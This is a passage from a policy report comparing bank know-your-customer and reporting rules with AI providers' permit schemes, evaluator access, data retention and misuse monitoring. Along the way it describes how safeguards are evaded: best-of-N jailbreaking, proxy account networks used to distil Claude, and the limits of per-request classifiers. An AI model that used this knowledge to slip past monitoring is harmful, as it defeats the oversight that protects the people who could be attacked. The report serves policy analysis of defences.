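| What the evaluator may disclose | That it considers a redaction excessive | How redactions or refused confirmations affected its conclusions | How restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

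Transluce faces a serious restriction on internal models. Its staff will test at least one such model, but the public won't learn the results, even if they are alarming. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain a restriction essential to the project. Under terms quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, if OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal. This right is valuable because readers at least know that the evidence is incomplete, and a company that refuses often will look bad.

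METR's experience at Anthropic shows the value and the limits of these terms. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It also said that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration, which suggests that METR was free to criticize the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster, so outsiders can read METR's conclusion but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

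Providers can also delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods". A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, as it does for ordinary software. It makes much less sense for a finding that the company ignored its own safety rules, because publishing it would help attackers little. A finding published after a model's release also comes too late to influence the decision to release it.

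### Who should choose the examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The comparison helps explain why evaluators need to work inside the company, but unlike banks, Anthropic and OpenAI choose who examines them. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees it admits. It can reasonably screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest, but it would be a party to any dispute over whether it rejected someone for being a tough critic.

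Payment adds to the conflict. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in, or depend financially on, the company they evaluate. But Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has other reasons to stay on good terms with providers. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged pooled or government funding would be better.

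Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. But it depends on OpenAI for access and hopes for a deeper assessment in early 2027, though the two haven't settled the details. An evaluator in that position may worry that it won't be invited back if its report is harsh. Its reputation also gives it a reason to be honest, and METR's criticism of Anthropic suggests that this has some effect. The greater danger may be that a provider never invites its toughest critics, which outsiders would find hard to detect.

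An independent body could choose evaluators, pay them from a pooled fund and rule on disputed redactions. It would have to protect the secrets of several competing providers, and they would need to trust it to do so. It could start from AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including sufficient technical access.

Giving the job to a government would solve some problems and create others. The UK's institute doesn't need a provider's money, but it does need access to American models, which the US government can block, as it did in June. The institute presumably regained access to Fable in July but may have waited longer for Mythos 5. The US government's secret list of trusted partners is also a poor model for choosing evaluators fairly.

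A protected right of access would be more useful to university researchers, since no company has room for hundreds of them in its offices. A provider would have to give a set level of access to anyone who met published criteria, and could refuse only for stated reasons, such as a specific security risk. It also couldn't cancel a permit because of an embarrassing paper. The liability protection that Hurel and colleagues propose would help, but it is a contract term, so it covers only researchers the provider has already admitted.

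A right of access would have to specify what researchers get. Signatories to the EU's code of practice already commit to giving independent evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", but the code doesn't define "sufficient". A workable right might guarantee vetted researchers stable model versions and log-probabilities, and leave an independent body to decide who gets helpful-only models or deep access to internals, because mistakes there would be more dangerous.

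## What the law makes providers check and report: banks, cloud computing and the EU AI Act

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how closely to check a permit holder and whether to report a suspicious one to the authorities, but banks have much less choice. The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, which Congress has extended several times, requires them to identify their customers, monitor their activity and report suspicions to the Treasury. Designers of AI permits often borrow the identity checks from these rules. They pay less attention to the reporting duty, although it costs banks about as much as the identity checks and causes many of the system's problems.

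### What a bank has to do

When a small import company wants to open an account, the bank has to verify the company's identity and find out who is behind it, because criminals often hide behind shell companies. FinCEN's *Information on Complying with the Customer Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule* requires the bank to identify anyone who owns at least 25 per cent of the company, plus a person who controls it. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Bank Secrecy Act.) The bank also has to understand what the company wants the account for, and uses the answer to build a risk profile.

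The bank can compare later activity with the profile. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must report a transaction of $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime or that the customer is trying to evade the reporting rules. It must also report a transaction of that size if it has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for the customer, unless the bank finds a reasonable explanation. For example, large cash deposits are normal for a restaurant but unusual for a software consultancy. Feldman and colleagues propose that AI providers similarly check whether a scientist's activity departs from their stated research.

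A bank has 30 days to file a suspicious activity report, or 60 if it has no suspect, and must phone law enforcement immediately about laundering in progress. It must keep the report and the evidence for five years. It may not tell the customer, and if somebody subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse to produce it and inform FinCEN. The law protects the bank from lawsuits over what it reports.

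An AI provider would find it hard to keep its reports secret in the same way. A bank can sometimes let a suspicious payment through and report it without telling the customer, but an AI provider that lets a dangerous request through may have supplied a working exploit. If the provider blocks the request, the user learns that it attracted attention. The $5,000 threshold also has no obvious equivalent for AI, because one short answer from a model can matter more than a million routine ones.

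Banks can also share information with each other about suspected laundering and terrorism. More than 7,200 financial institutions have registered to do so, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Investigators can ask FinCEN to find out whether a suspect has accounts anywhere. In fiscal year 2025, they made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and organisations, and received 64,259 positive responses. The exclusion lists that Feldman and colleagues want AI providers to share would work similarly.

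These rules didn't work well until regulators punished banks for ignoring them. Regulators left the reporting requirements unenforced from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied, according to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023). A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports. In fiscal year 2025, FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in penalties on TD Bank, the cash-transport firm Brink's and a casino. Companies could easily ignore an AI reporting law that lacked inspections or fines, as most banks ignored the early Bank Secrecy Act.

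### Millions of reports

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025 (about 13,000 a day), up from 4.3 million three years earlier. They also filed 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000, which the law requires even when nothing looks suspicious.

Investigators and other authorised users searched the database more than 63.9 million times that year. In 88.6 per cent of the cases that Internal Revenue Service (IRS) criminal investigators opened, the main subject appeared in at least one filing. But only 11.7 per cent of their investigations began with a filing, so the reports seem more useful for following up known suspects than for finding new ones.

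The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, divided the 5,957 FBI arrests linked to these filings by 28.7 million reports of all kinds, and calculated a success rate of 0.02 per cent. This calculation is harsh, because three quarters of the reports were routine cash reports and the FBI isn't the only agency that arrests people. Cato's better argument is that if reports help mainly after somebody has noticed a crime, the police could get a warrant for the records instead. A warrant works well when investigators know which bank to ask, but they can also use a central database to find accounts they didn't know existed.

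Nobody knows what share of suspicious activity reports prove useful. Law enforcement agencies usually don't keep track, according to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), so FinCEN can't tell banks which reports helped. (The GAO, or Government Accountability Office, audits the government for Congress.) For the cash reports, RegReport's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) cites a GAO finding that agencies accessed about 5.4 per cent of them through FinCEN's portal between 2014 and 2023. The share accessed is presumably higher for suspicious activity reports, since banks pick those out as suspicious.

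Egan and Heim cite an estimate from LexisNexis Risk Solutions that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. LexisNexis sells compliance products, so it has a reason to describe the burden as large. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) examined 11 banks, whose direct compliance costs ranged from about $14,000 to $21 million in 2018. These costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and less than 1 per cent at each of the three largest. On average, verifying identities accounted for 29 per cent of compliance costs and reporting for 28 per cent.

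Eleven banks don't represent a whole industry, but the pattern is unsurprising because a small bank needs much of the same software and training as a large one. A legal duty to vet AI users would probably also be less of a burden for OpenAI than for a start-up with one specialised biology model.

### Too many reports, and too few customers

A bank may face a large fine for missing a report but risks little by filing an unnecessary one. According to PYMNTS, many banks used to file a suspicious activity report whenever a customer's cash transactions passed $10,000 in a day, even for a busy restaurant. In October 2025 FinCEN and the banking regulators explained that a bank has to file only if it has reason to suspect that the customer arranged the transactions to avoid the reporting rules. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) quotes the Treasury's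 John Hurley, who wanted useful reports rather than ones "overwhelming the system with noise".

In April, FinCEN (2026) then proposed reforming banks' anti-money-laundering programmes to make them more effective. The figures for fiscal year 2025 are too early to show whether any of these measures has reduced the number of reports of little use.

AI providers could produce unnecessary reports even faster. A security team with a permit may spend all day asking for exploits and analysing malicious software. If the law punished providers for every report they missed and protected them when they filed unnecessary ones, their safest course would be to forward every request their filters flagged. The police would receive thousands of reports about people doing their jobs, and only an occasional report about a criminal.

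Banks can also limit their risk by dropping customers. *De-risking*, from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, describes how some British banks stopped serving entire categories of customers they associated with money laundering. Money transmitters, charities and financial technology companies were affected most. The FCA insists that banks can manage the risk without doing this. Thomson Reuters reports that in the United States, embassies and charities were among the first to lose services after the September 2001 attacks. The practice later cut off people in some countries from money their relatives were sending home.

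The banks' decision makes commercial sense. A small charity that works in a war zone brings in little revenue but takes a lot of checking, and one mistake could cost the bank millions. Independent security researchers are in a similar position with AI providers. OpenAI has already closed its Red tier to new individual applicants, though no law required it to. A heavy penalty for admitting the wrong person would give other providers a reason to do the same.

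### Checking the customers of cloud companies

Egan and Heim proposed in 2023 to apply the banking approach to cloud companies, which rent out the chips used to train AI models. The checks would apply only to customers who used a very large amount of computing power, initially about as much as it took to train GPT-4. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, so the checks would have affected few customers at first. Cloud companies charge by the hour for each chip, so they could calculate a customer's total computing use from the bill without looking at the customer's code or data.

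Above the threshold, the cloud company would verify the customer's registration, directors and beneficial owners and ask in general terms what the computing was for. It would then watch for changes, such as a customer that seemed to be training a new model after saying it would run a finished one. It would report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government. Warning signs might include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models need.

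The scheme has an advantage over chip export controls because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

Customers could evade the checks by splitting a project among several cloud companies so that none of them saw the total. Bank customers evade reporting in a similar way when they break up a large cash deposit, a crime known as structuring. Cloud companies could catch some of this by comparing records, but Egan and Heim warn that antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can share. A customer's stated purpose is also hard to check, especially since some cloud services are designed to hide customers' data even from the company that runs them.

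The proposal covers the training of powerful models but not the use of finished ones. Someone who wants a model to write ransomware needs very little computing power and would stay far below the threshold. The proposal could complement a permit by making it harder for a refused applicant to train a comparable model in secret, but few applicants could afford to try.

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed a similar rule. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report foreigners who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The bureau accepted comments until 29 April 2024, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). The proposal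 rested partly on President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in March 2025, and it doesn't appear to have become final since.

### The chip rule of November 2026

A different rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows that the centre will give restricted foreign companies remote access to a large amount of computing power. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or owners in China or other listed countries. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier can't protect itself by not asking.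 It must find out whether a foreign data centre serves restricted companies and treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

Cloud companies often sell through intermediaries, so suppliers may need to know their customers' customers, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises. Permit schemes have the same difficulty when consultancies use a model for clients. Some existing data centre arrangements have 90 days to get a licence.

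The rule also departs from the cloud computing guidance that was still in force during the Fable dispute in June. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. On 30 July the bill was waiting for a Senate vote, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), and it had still not become law in mid-November, when the bureau went ahead with the rule. A company that challenged the rule in court would have a good argument that the bureau had once doubted its own authority.

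Jones Day adds that a licence may be needed when someone uses the remote access to train or supply models for restricted companies. The rule could affect which firms an AI provider serves from a foreign data centre. But like the June directive, it distinguishes customers by origin rather than conduct.

### The EU's duty to manage risk

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models that may pose systemic risks must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in another suitable way.

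artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) sets out what signatories do. Before release, they write a safety framework, work through scenarios in which the model could cause serious harm, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They have to leave a safety margin in case their tests missed a capability or users get round the safeguards. If the risk is too high, they must reduce it or hold the model back.

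After release, signatories can gather reports from users, run bug bounties, keep privacy-preserving logs and track violations of their usage rules. They must report serious incidents to regulators by deadlines that depend on severity, such as within two days for incidents that affect critical infrastructure. They keep incident reports for at least five years and other safety records for at least ten.

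These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 to comply.

None of this creates a general duty to identify each user. The Code lists "phased access controls" among the possible safeguards, and a permit scheme could serve as one. But a provider could instead rely on filters and on training the model to refuse, and let people use the model anonymously, if that kept the risk acceptable. A bank, by contrast, has to know who owns the import company, however good its software is at spotting laundering.

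The reporting duties differ too. Suppose a permit holder asks a model to plan an attack on a particular hospital and the provider blocks the request. A bank that stopped a comparable payment would have to report its suspicion, because its duty covers attempted transactions. An AI provider in the EU would take the violation of its usage rules into account in its risk assessment, but it probably would not have to report a serious incident, because the hospital was not harmed. The EU approach produces far fewer reports about innocent people, but it may also leave the police unaware of someone who then tries another model.

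The Code is more specific about independent evaluators. Signatories must offer enough evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available. They must publish how they choose evaluators and may not retaliate against those who test and publish in good faith. Their disclosure policies must normally let evaluators publish within 30 business days. The Code therefore already gives evaluators part of the right of access that university researchers lack.

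### Which duties are in force

Few of the measures that people describe as AI legislation have anything to do with checking users. State lawmakers in the US introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, on subjects that range from deepfakes to biased hiring software. These are the main rules on identifying and reporting customers, as they stood in early December 2026:

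| | US bank rules | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 chip rule | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Banks and other financial firms | US cloud companies and their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and data centres | Providers of the most capable models |
| Whom they must identify | Every customer, and the owners of companies | Foreign customers | Restricted foreign companies that get remote access | No general duty to identify users |
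| What they tell the government | Suspicions about particular customers | Foreigners' training of certain large models | Details needed for a licence | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
| Status | In force | Apparently never final | In force, with a 90-day transition for some data centres | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 |

China's real-name registration for AI users comes closer to a duty to identify each user.

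### Who pays for a permit holder's misuse

Contracts currently divide much of the responsibility between developers and permit holders. OpenAI's terms for biology research, for example, make the holder cover OpenAI's liabilities to third parties if the holder breaks the rules. This clause settles which of them ultimately pays, but a hospital harmed by the misuse could still try to sue either one because it never signed the contract. The clause also protects OpenAI only as far as the holder can pay. A drug company might be able to cover the damage from a serious attack, but an independent researcher could not.

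Curl and Rozenshtein list the "least-cost avoider" among the principles for designing AI policy, meaning that responsibility should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. For a permit, who that is depends on what went wrong.

The permit holder knows who is using its login, whether a client has authorised a test and what happens to an exploit after the model has written it. If a tester uses the exploit to extort money from a former client, the tester should be liable, and the provider should be exempt if it checked the tester properly and had no warning. The holder should also be liable if an employee lends out an account.

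The provider controls the application process and can see requests build up over weeks. If it approves a fake firm without checking references, it should share liability for what the permit holder does. If its staff see repeated signs of an attack and leave the permit active, the provider should be liable for the harm that follows, even if the holder lied on the application, because switching off the permit would have prevented that harm.

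Banking law requires banks to have written procedures "reasonably designed" to identify and monitor customers, and FinCEN examines whether banks follow the rules. Banks don't have to guarantee that no criminal will move money through an account. A comparable AI law could protect providers that meet published standards for vetting, monitoring and revocation, much as the differential access framework suggests. It could also protect providers that report a permit holder in good faith.

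Lawmakers would need to keep the reporting duty narrow to avoid a flood of reports like the one from banks. The duty might cover credible attempts to cause serious harm, such as a plan to attack a named hospital without permission, and exclude ordinary blocked requests. Penalties could apply to providers that repeatedly ignored such attempts, but not to those that misjudged a single case. The agency receiving the reports would also have to tell providers which ones were useful, something American law enforcement has struggled to do for banks.

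If the law protects careful providers and the culprit has no money, the hospital would bear the loss. Requiring every permit holder to carry insurance would help, but many bug hunters couldn't afford a policy that covered an attack on a hospital. A fund that providers paid into, in proportion to how many high-risk permits they grant, would compensate victims without pricing those researchers out. Each provider's contribution would need a cap, or providers would again have a reason to drop anyone who looked risky.

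## How providers monitor permit holders, and the conflict with privacy

A provider relies largely on refusals to stop ordinary customers from launching attacks, because a model that won't write an exploit gives a criminal little to misuse. A permit deliberately removes some of those refusals, and in Anthropic's tests on simulated attacks, Red Team Access removed every block. The provider must then judge from a holder's conduct whether the target is a client or a victim. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes Anthropic's programme as a trade in which security specialists accept closer monitoring in return for models without filters.

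### From a flag to a suspension

Monitoring starts with a classifier, a program that scores each request or answer for danger. A high score usually leads to a block for an ordinary customer, but the provider may just record a permit holder's score, since the holder has permission to ask for exploits.

A classifier that judges one request at a time often misses misuse that is only apparent across several requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then about remote access and which security tools can detect it in another. Either conversation could be ordinary research, but together they may be preparation for an attack. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example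 of "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work.

The provider therefore also needs software that compares an account's requests over days or weeks. The comparison can also reveal a stolen login, if the requests suddenly differ from the owner's usual ones.

Houze's example is much less useful for judging a permit holder, because a penetration tester does those things for a living. The provider would need to know whether the target company had agreed to the test. The advance approval that Anthropic requires for an in-house red team's tests doesn't provide this information, because the application doesn't ask for a list of targets. A provider could require holders to register each target before they start, then use software to look for activity against any other target. But the provider would then learn which companies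 were testing their defences and when, which some clients wouldn't like.

A person then has to review the flagged conversation. At Anthropic, only a small group of approved reviewers can open these conversations, and the system records each access in a log they can't alter. If they find misuse, the company can suspend the account or withdraw the permit. Speed matters most when a login has been stolen, and the honest holder will usually be grateful for the interruption. If the doubt is about a client's consent, the reviewer can ask for the contract before acting, unless an attack seems to be under way.

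The last step is referral to the authorities, which is mostly voluntary, unlike the suspicious activity reports that banks must file. One exception is child sexual abuse material, which US law requires OpenAI to report. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the company keeps flagged images for manual review even when a customer has zero data retention.

### 24,000 fraudulent accounts

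Providers can identify customers who got through the sign-up checks by looking for patterns across accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that produced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic attributes the accounts to campaigns by three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and says the companies wanted the exchanges to train their own models.

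Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. According to its post, the companies got around this by using proxy services, which resell access from large networks of fake accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the training requests with unrelated ones from other customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

The totals average fewer than 700 exchanges per account, so a typical account needn't have looked busy. Individual requests could look innocent too. Anthropic's sample prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is suspicious only when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Anthropic traced Moonshot's campaign through request metadata (information about a request other than its text)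 that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. Anthropic competes with them and cites the campaigns to argue for export controls. Its claims about who was responsible therefore deserve more caution than its count of accounts, which comes from its own records.

The post also reports that fraudsters most often exploited educational accounts, security research programmes and accounts for start-ups. Anthropic has since strengthened verification for all three. Providers want to help these customers, so they have a reason to make applying easy. The same is largely true of researchers and small security firms that apply for permits.

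Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through each route or what checks they had passed. The campaign therefore shows that Anthropic's sign-up checks failed on a large scale, but not that today's permit checks would. Identity checks should do more to stop mass copying of a model than to stop a single determined attacker. A proxy service would find it expensive to supply 20,000 passports with matching faces, but a ransomware gang may need only one account, for which it could borrow or buy an identity.

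### What vetting adds to monitoring

A simple calculation helps to show how vetting and monitoring work together. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a permit and ten of them are malicious. Monitoring eventually flags 90 per cent of malicious holders and 1 per cent of honest ones. If the provider admits everybody, the number of flags is

10 × 0.9 + 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9 + 100 = 109

Now suppose the provider vets applicants first, and this keeps out eight of the ten malicious ones but also refuses 5 per cent of the honest ones. These figures are invented but not especially pessimistic.

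| | Monitoring only | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious permit holders | 10 | 2 |
| Honest applicants refused | 0 | About 500 |
| Holders flagged | About 109 | About 97 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8% | 2% |
| Malicious holders never flagged | 1 | 0.2 on average |

Vetting cuts the number of malicious holders who escape notice from one to 0.2. It also stops the other malicious applicants from doing damage before monitoring catches them, which matters a great deal if an attack takes only an afternoon. But it also leaves about 500 honest people without a permit.

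Vetting hardly reduces the reviewers' work, because nearly all the flags come from honest holders. It also makes each flag less likely to be correct. Reviewers find one malicious holder for every 12 people they investigate without vetting, but only one for every 54 with it, and a reviewer who has just cleared 50 honest testers may well clear the next person too quickly. Better monitoring would help reviewers more than stricter vetting. If the software flagged only 0.1 per cent of honest holders, the vetted group would produce about 11 flags, and 16 per cent of them would be correct.

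Malicious applicants who get past vetting are probably also better than the others at avoiding detection, which the calculation does not account for. Suppose monitoring would catch all eight of the clumsy applicants but, on average, only one of the two skilled ones. If everybody were admitted, it would still catch 90 per cent and miss one person. Vetting removes the eight whom monitoring would have caught anyway, so on average one malicious holder still escapes. The main benefit of vetting is then that it prevents the harm those eight could have done before monitoring flagged them.

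When so few flags are correct, a provider can't reasonably suspend every permit holder its software flags. Someone has to read what the holder wrote first, but under zero data retention the provider has no stored text to review.

### Thirty days of logs

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required prompts and answers from its strongest models to be kept for at least 30 days, because it decided these models were too dangerous to offer without retention. The "covered models", as Anthropic calls them, include Mythos 5.2 and the publicly available Fable 5.2, according to its *Covered Models*. The rule applies regardless of use, so it covers a bank that wants Fable only to summarise contracts as well as a team writing exploits.

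Anthropic requires everyone in the Cyber Verification Program to accept data retention, even when they use Opus and Sonnet models that aren't on the covered list. However, organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use every model in the programme with zero data retention for internal work. This is less strict than the outright exclusion in the *Cyber Use Case* form. An organisation that builds the model into a defensive product for customers must still keep retention on.

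Anthropic offers the exemption for Fable to eligible organisations with strict privacy or regulatory duties. The exemption lasts until its replacement is ready, and Anthropic can withdraw it in response to misuse. Anthropic's classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the company can't compare an exempt organisation's old conversations.

The rule has been costly for Anthropic. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5. According to The Next Web, the company predicted in its August risk report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", and that it might lose business if competitors didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) covered OpenAI's alternative the same month.

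By default, OpenAI also keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but approved business customers can exclude their content. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention for a particular customer and model. Under Safety Retention, which it reserves for investigating or preventing severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and let staff read it. It must first notify the customer in writing. This notice is fair to an honest company, but a criminal who received it would presumably stop or move elsewhere.

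### Why permit holders want secrecy

Security testers have unusually good reasons to object to having their prompts logged. A month of a red team's prompts could contain a map of a client's network, unpatched flaws and working code to exploit them. An intruder who stole a provider's logs could get this information about many clients at once. Some testers will also have signed confidentiality agreements that forbid them to share this information.

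Outside evaluators face a similar problem, since a test loses its value if the questions leak. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of AI reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 to avoid exposing its private questions.

Anthropic automatically deletes retained conversations unless its systems flag them or the law requires it to keep them. According to the comparison, it can keep flagged content for up to two years. A working exploit is presumably more likely to trigger a flag than a routine code review, so Anthropic may keep a tester's most sensitive conversations longest.

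Courts and governments may also want logs. In *The New York Times*' copyright suit, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats it would normally have deleted, including some users had erased. OpenAI said customers with zero data retention were unaffected because it had never kept their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warned that "safety monitoring" and "potential government visibility" had become adjacent concepts. A European testing firm that works for its own government could reasonably ask whether American officials might obtain its records.

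Permit holders can't expect complete secrecy, because they asked for help that the provider considers too dangerous to give ordinary customers. But the provider may not need to read everything to supervise them. Both companies have tried to separate the software that looks for patterns from the people who can read the text.

### Letting the customer keep the data

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the company's attempt to reconcile monitoring with privacy. A customer can store its prompts and answers in its own cloud account, encrypted with keys it controls. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, or a stolen login. It sends any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate them.

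More than 100 organisations, including some of the largest US banks, helped with the design. They told Anthropic they already monitored their staff and had people cleared to read confidential material, so they wanted those people, rather than Anthropic's, to review the flags. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that Munish Kumar Sharma, Wells Fargo's chief information security officer, is among those who endorsed the result. Anthropic charges nothing, but customers pay their cloud company for storage.

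This should work well if a bank's employee goes rogue or a thief steals a login, because the bank wants to know. It works badly if the customer is dishonest, because a front company would receive the warning about its own attack and could ignore it. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention Anthropic receiving a copy of the flag. Without one, the scheme would depend heavily on the original vetting and would be poorly suited to permits for writing exploits. The safeguards were still not generally available in early December.

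OpenAI generally requires Private Safety Processing when customers use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Software looks for patterns across related requests, and the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI learns only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) points out that a customer who wants to appeal would need to share relevant information with OpenAI.

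The arrangements differ in who can investigate:

| | Where the content is | Who gets the alert | Who can read flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's standard retention | With Anthropic or the cloud service | Anthropic | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all privacy options | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer's staff |
| OpenAI's zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage the customer controls | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer's staff |
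| OpenAI's Private Retention | Encrypted on OpenAI's systems | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if flagged | OpenAI | OpenAI's reviewers |

An outline is weak evidence about a permit holder, because a label such as "exploit development, high severity" would describe a Red permit holder's normal work. If only 2 per cent of flags were right, as in the vetted group above, suspending people on the alert alone would be a mistake 49 times out of 50. OpenAI would have to ask the holder to explain. Most honest holders could probably do so, but OpenAI might be unable to tell one bound by a client's confidentiality agreement from a criminal who refused.

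The system still protects privacy better than keeping everyone's logs. In the example, about 95 of the roughly 9,500 honest holders would come under pressure to show their work to OpenAI. A provider could reduce the pressure further by letting an independent reviewer with a duty of confidentiality read the disputed material.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the provider to keep the alert. He was describing Anthropic's policy before its September announcement, which moved the company towards OpenAI's position and arguably past it. Gogia also noted that no system can detect behaviour over time without storing some information. "Zero data retention" here means that the provider doesn't keep the content, though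 someone else may.

### Whether the software can keep a secret

A provider's promise that its employees can't read the data doesn't cover its systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that in both designs, the provider's own software has to unlock the text to scan it. A bug or a deliberate change could expose that text. When the comparison appeared, neither company had published an independent audit or its specific criteria for flagging text. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, which gives outsiders more to examine but doesn't replace an audit.

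In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, proposes stronger guarantees. Confidential computing processes data in a sealed area of the processor that even the machine's operator can't normally inspect. Remote attestation lets a customer check cryptographically which program is running there. The customer could then confirm that the program sends out only a category and severity, rather than rely on the provider's word.

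Tetali lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems. Updates are especially awkward for security work because a provider has to change its detector quickly when attackers find a way round it, and requiring customers to approve each new version would delay the change. If the provider publishes the detector so that customers can inspect it, attackers can study it too.

### Clouds, resellers and other blind spots

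Many companies use these models through a cloud service, so the provider may not hold the records even under its standard rules. Amazon keeps the retained data when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service that offers models from several companies, whereas Anthropic handles the data for customers of the separate Claude Platform on AWS.

Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of Anthropic's safety flags, which the Cyber Verification Program normally requires. For now, Anthropic therefore limits the programme on Bedrock to organisations with an exemption from data retention. This is odd, because these are the organisations whose conversations Anthropic has agreed not to keep. On Google's Agent Platform, a permit holder has to switch on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location.

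Holders must also link their cloud accounts to their Anthropic account and prove that they control them. This connects activity across those accounts to one named holder, but it can't reveal an account the holder opened under another name.

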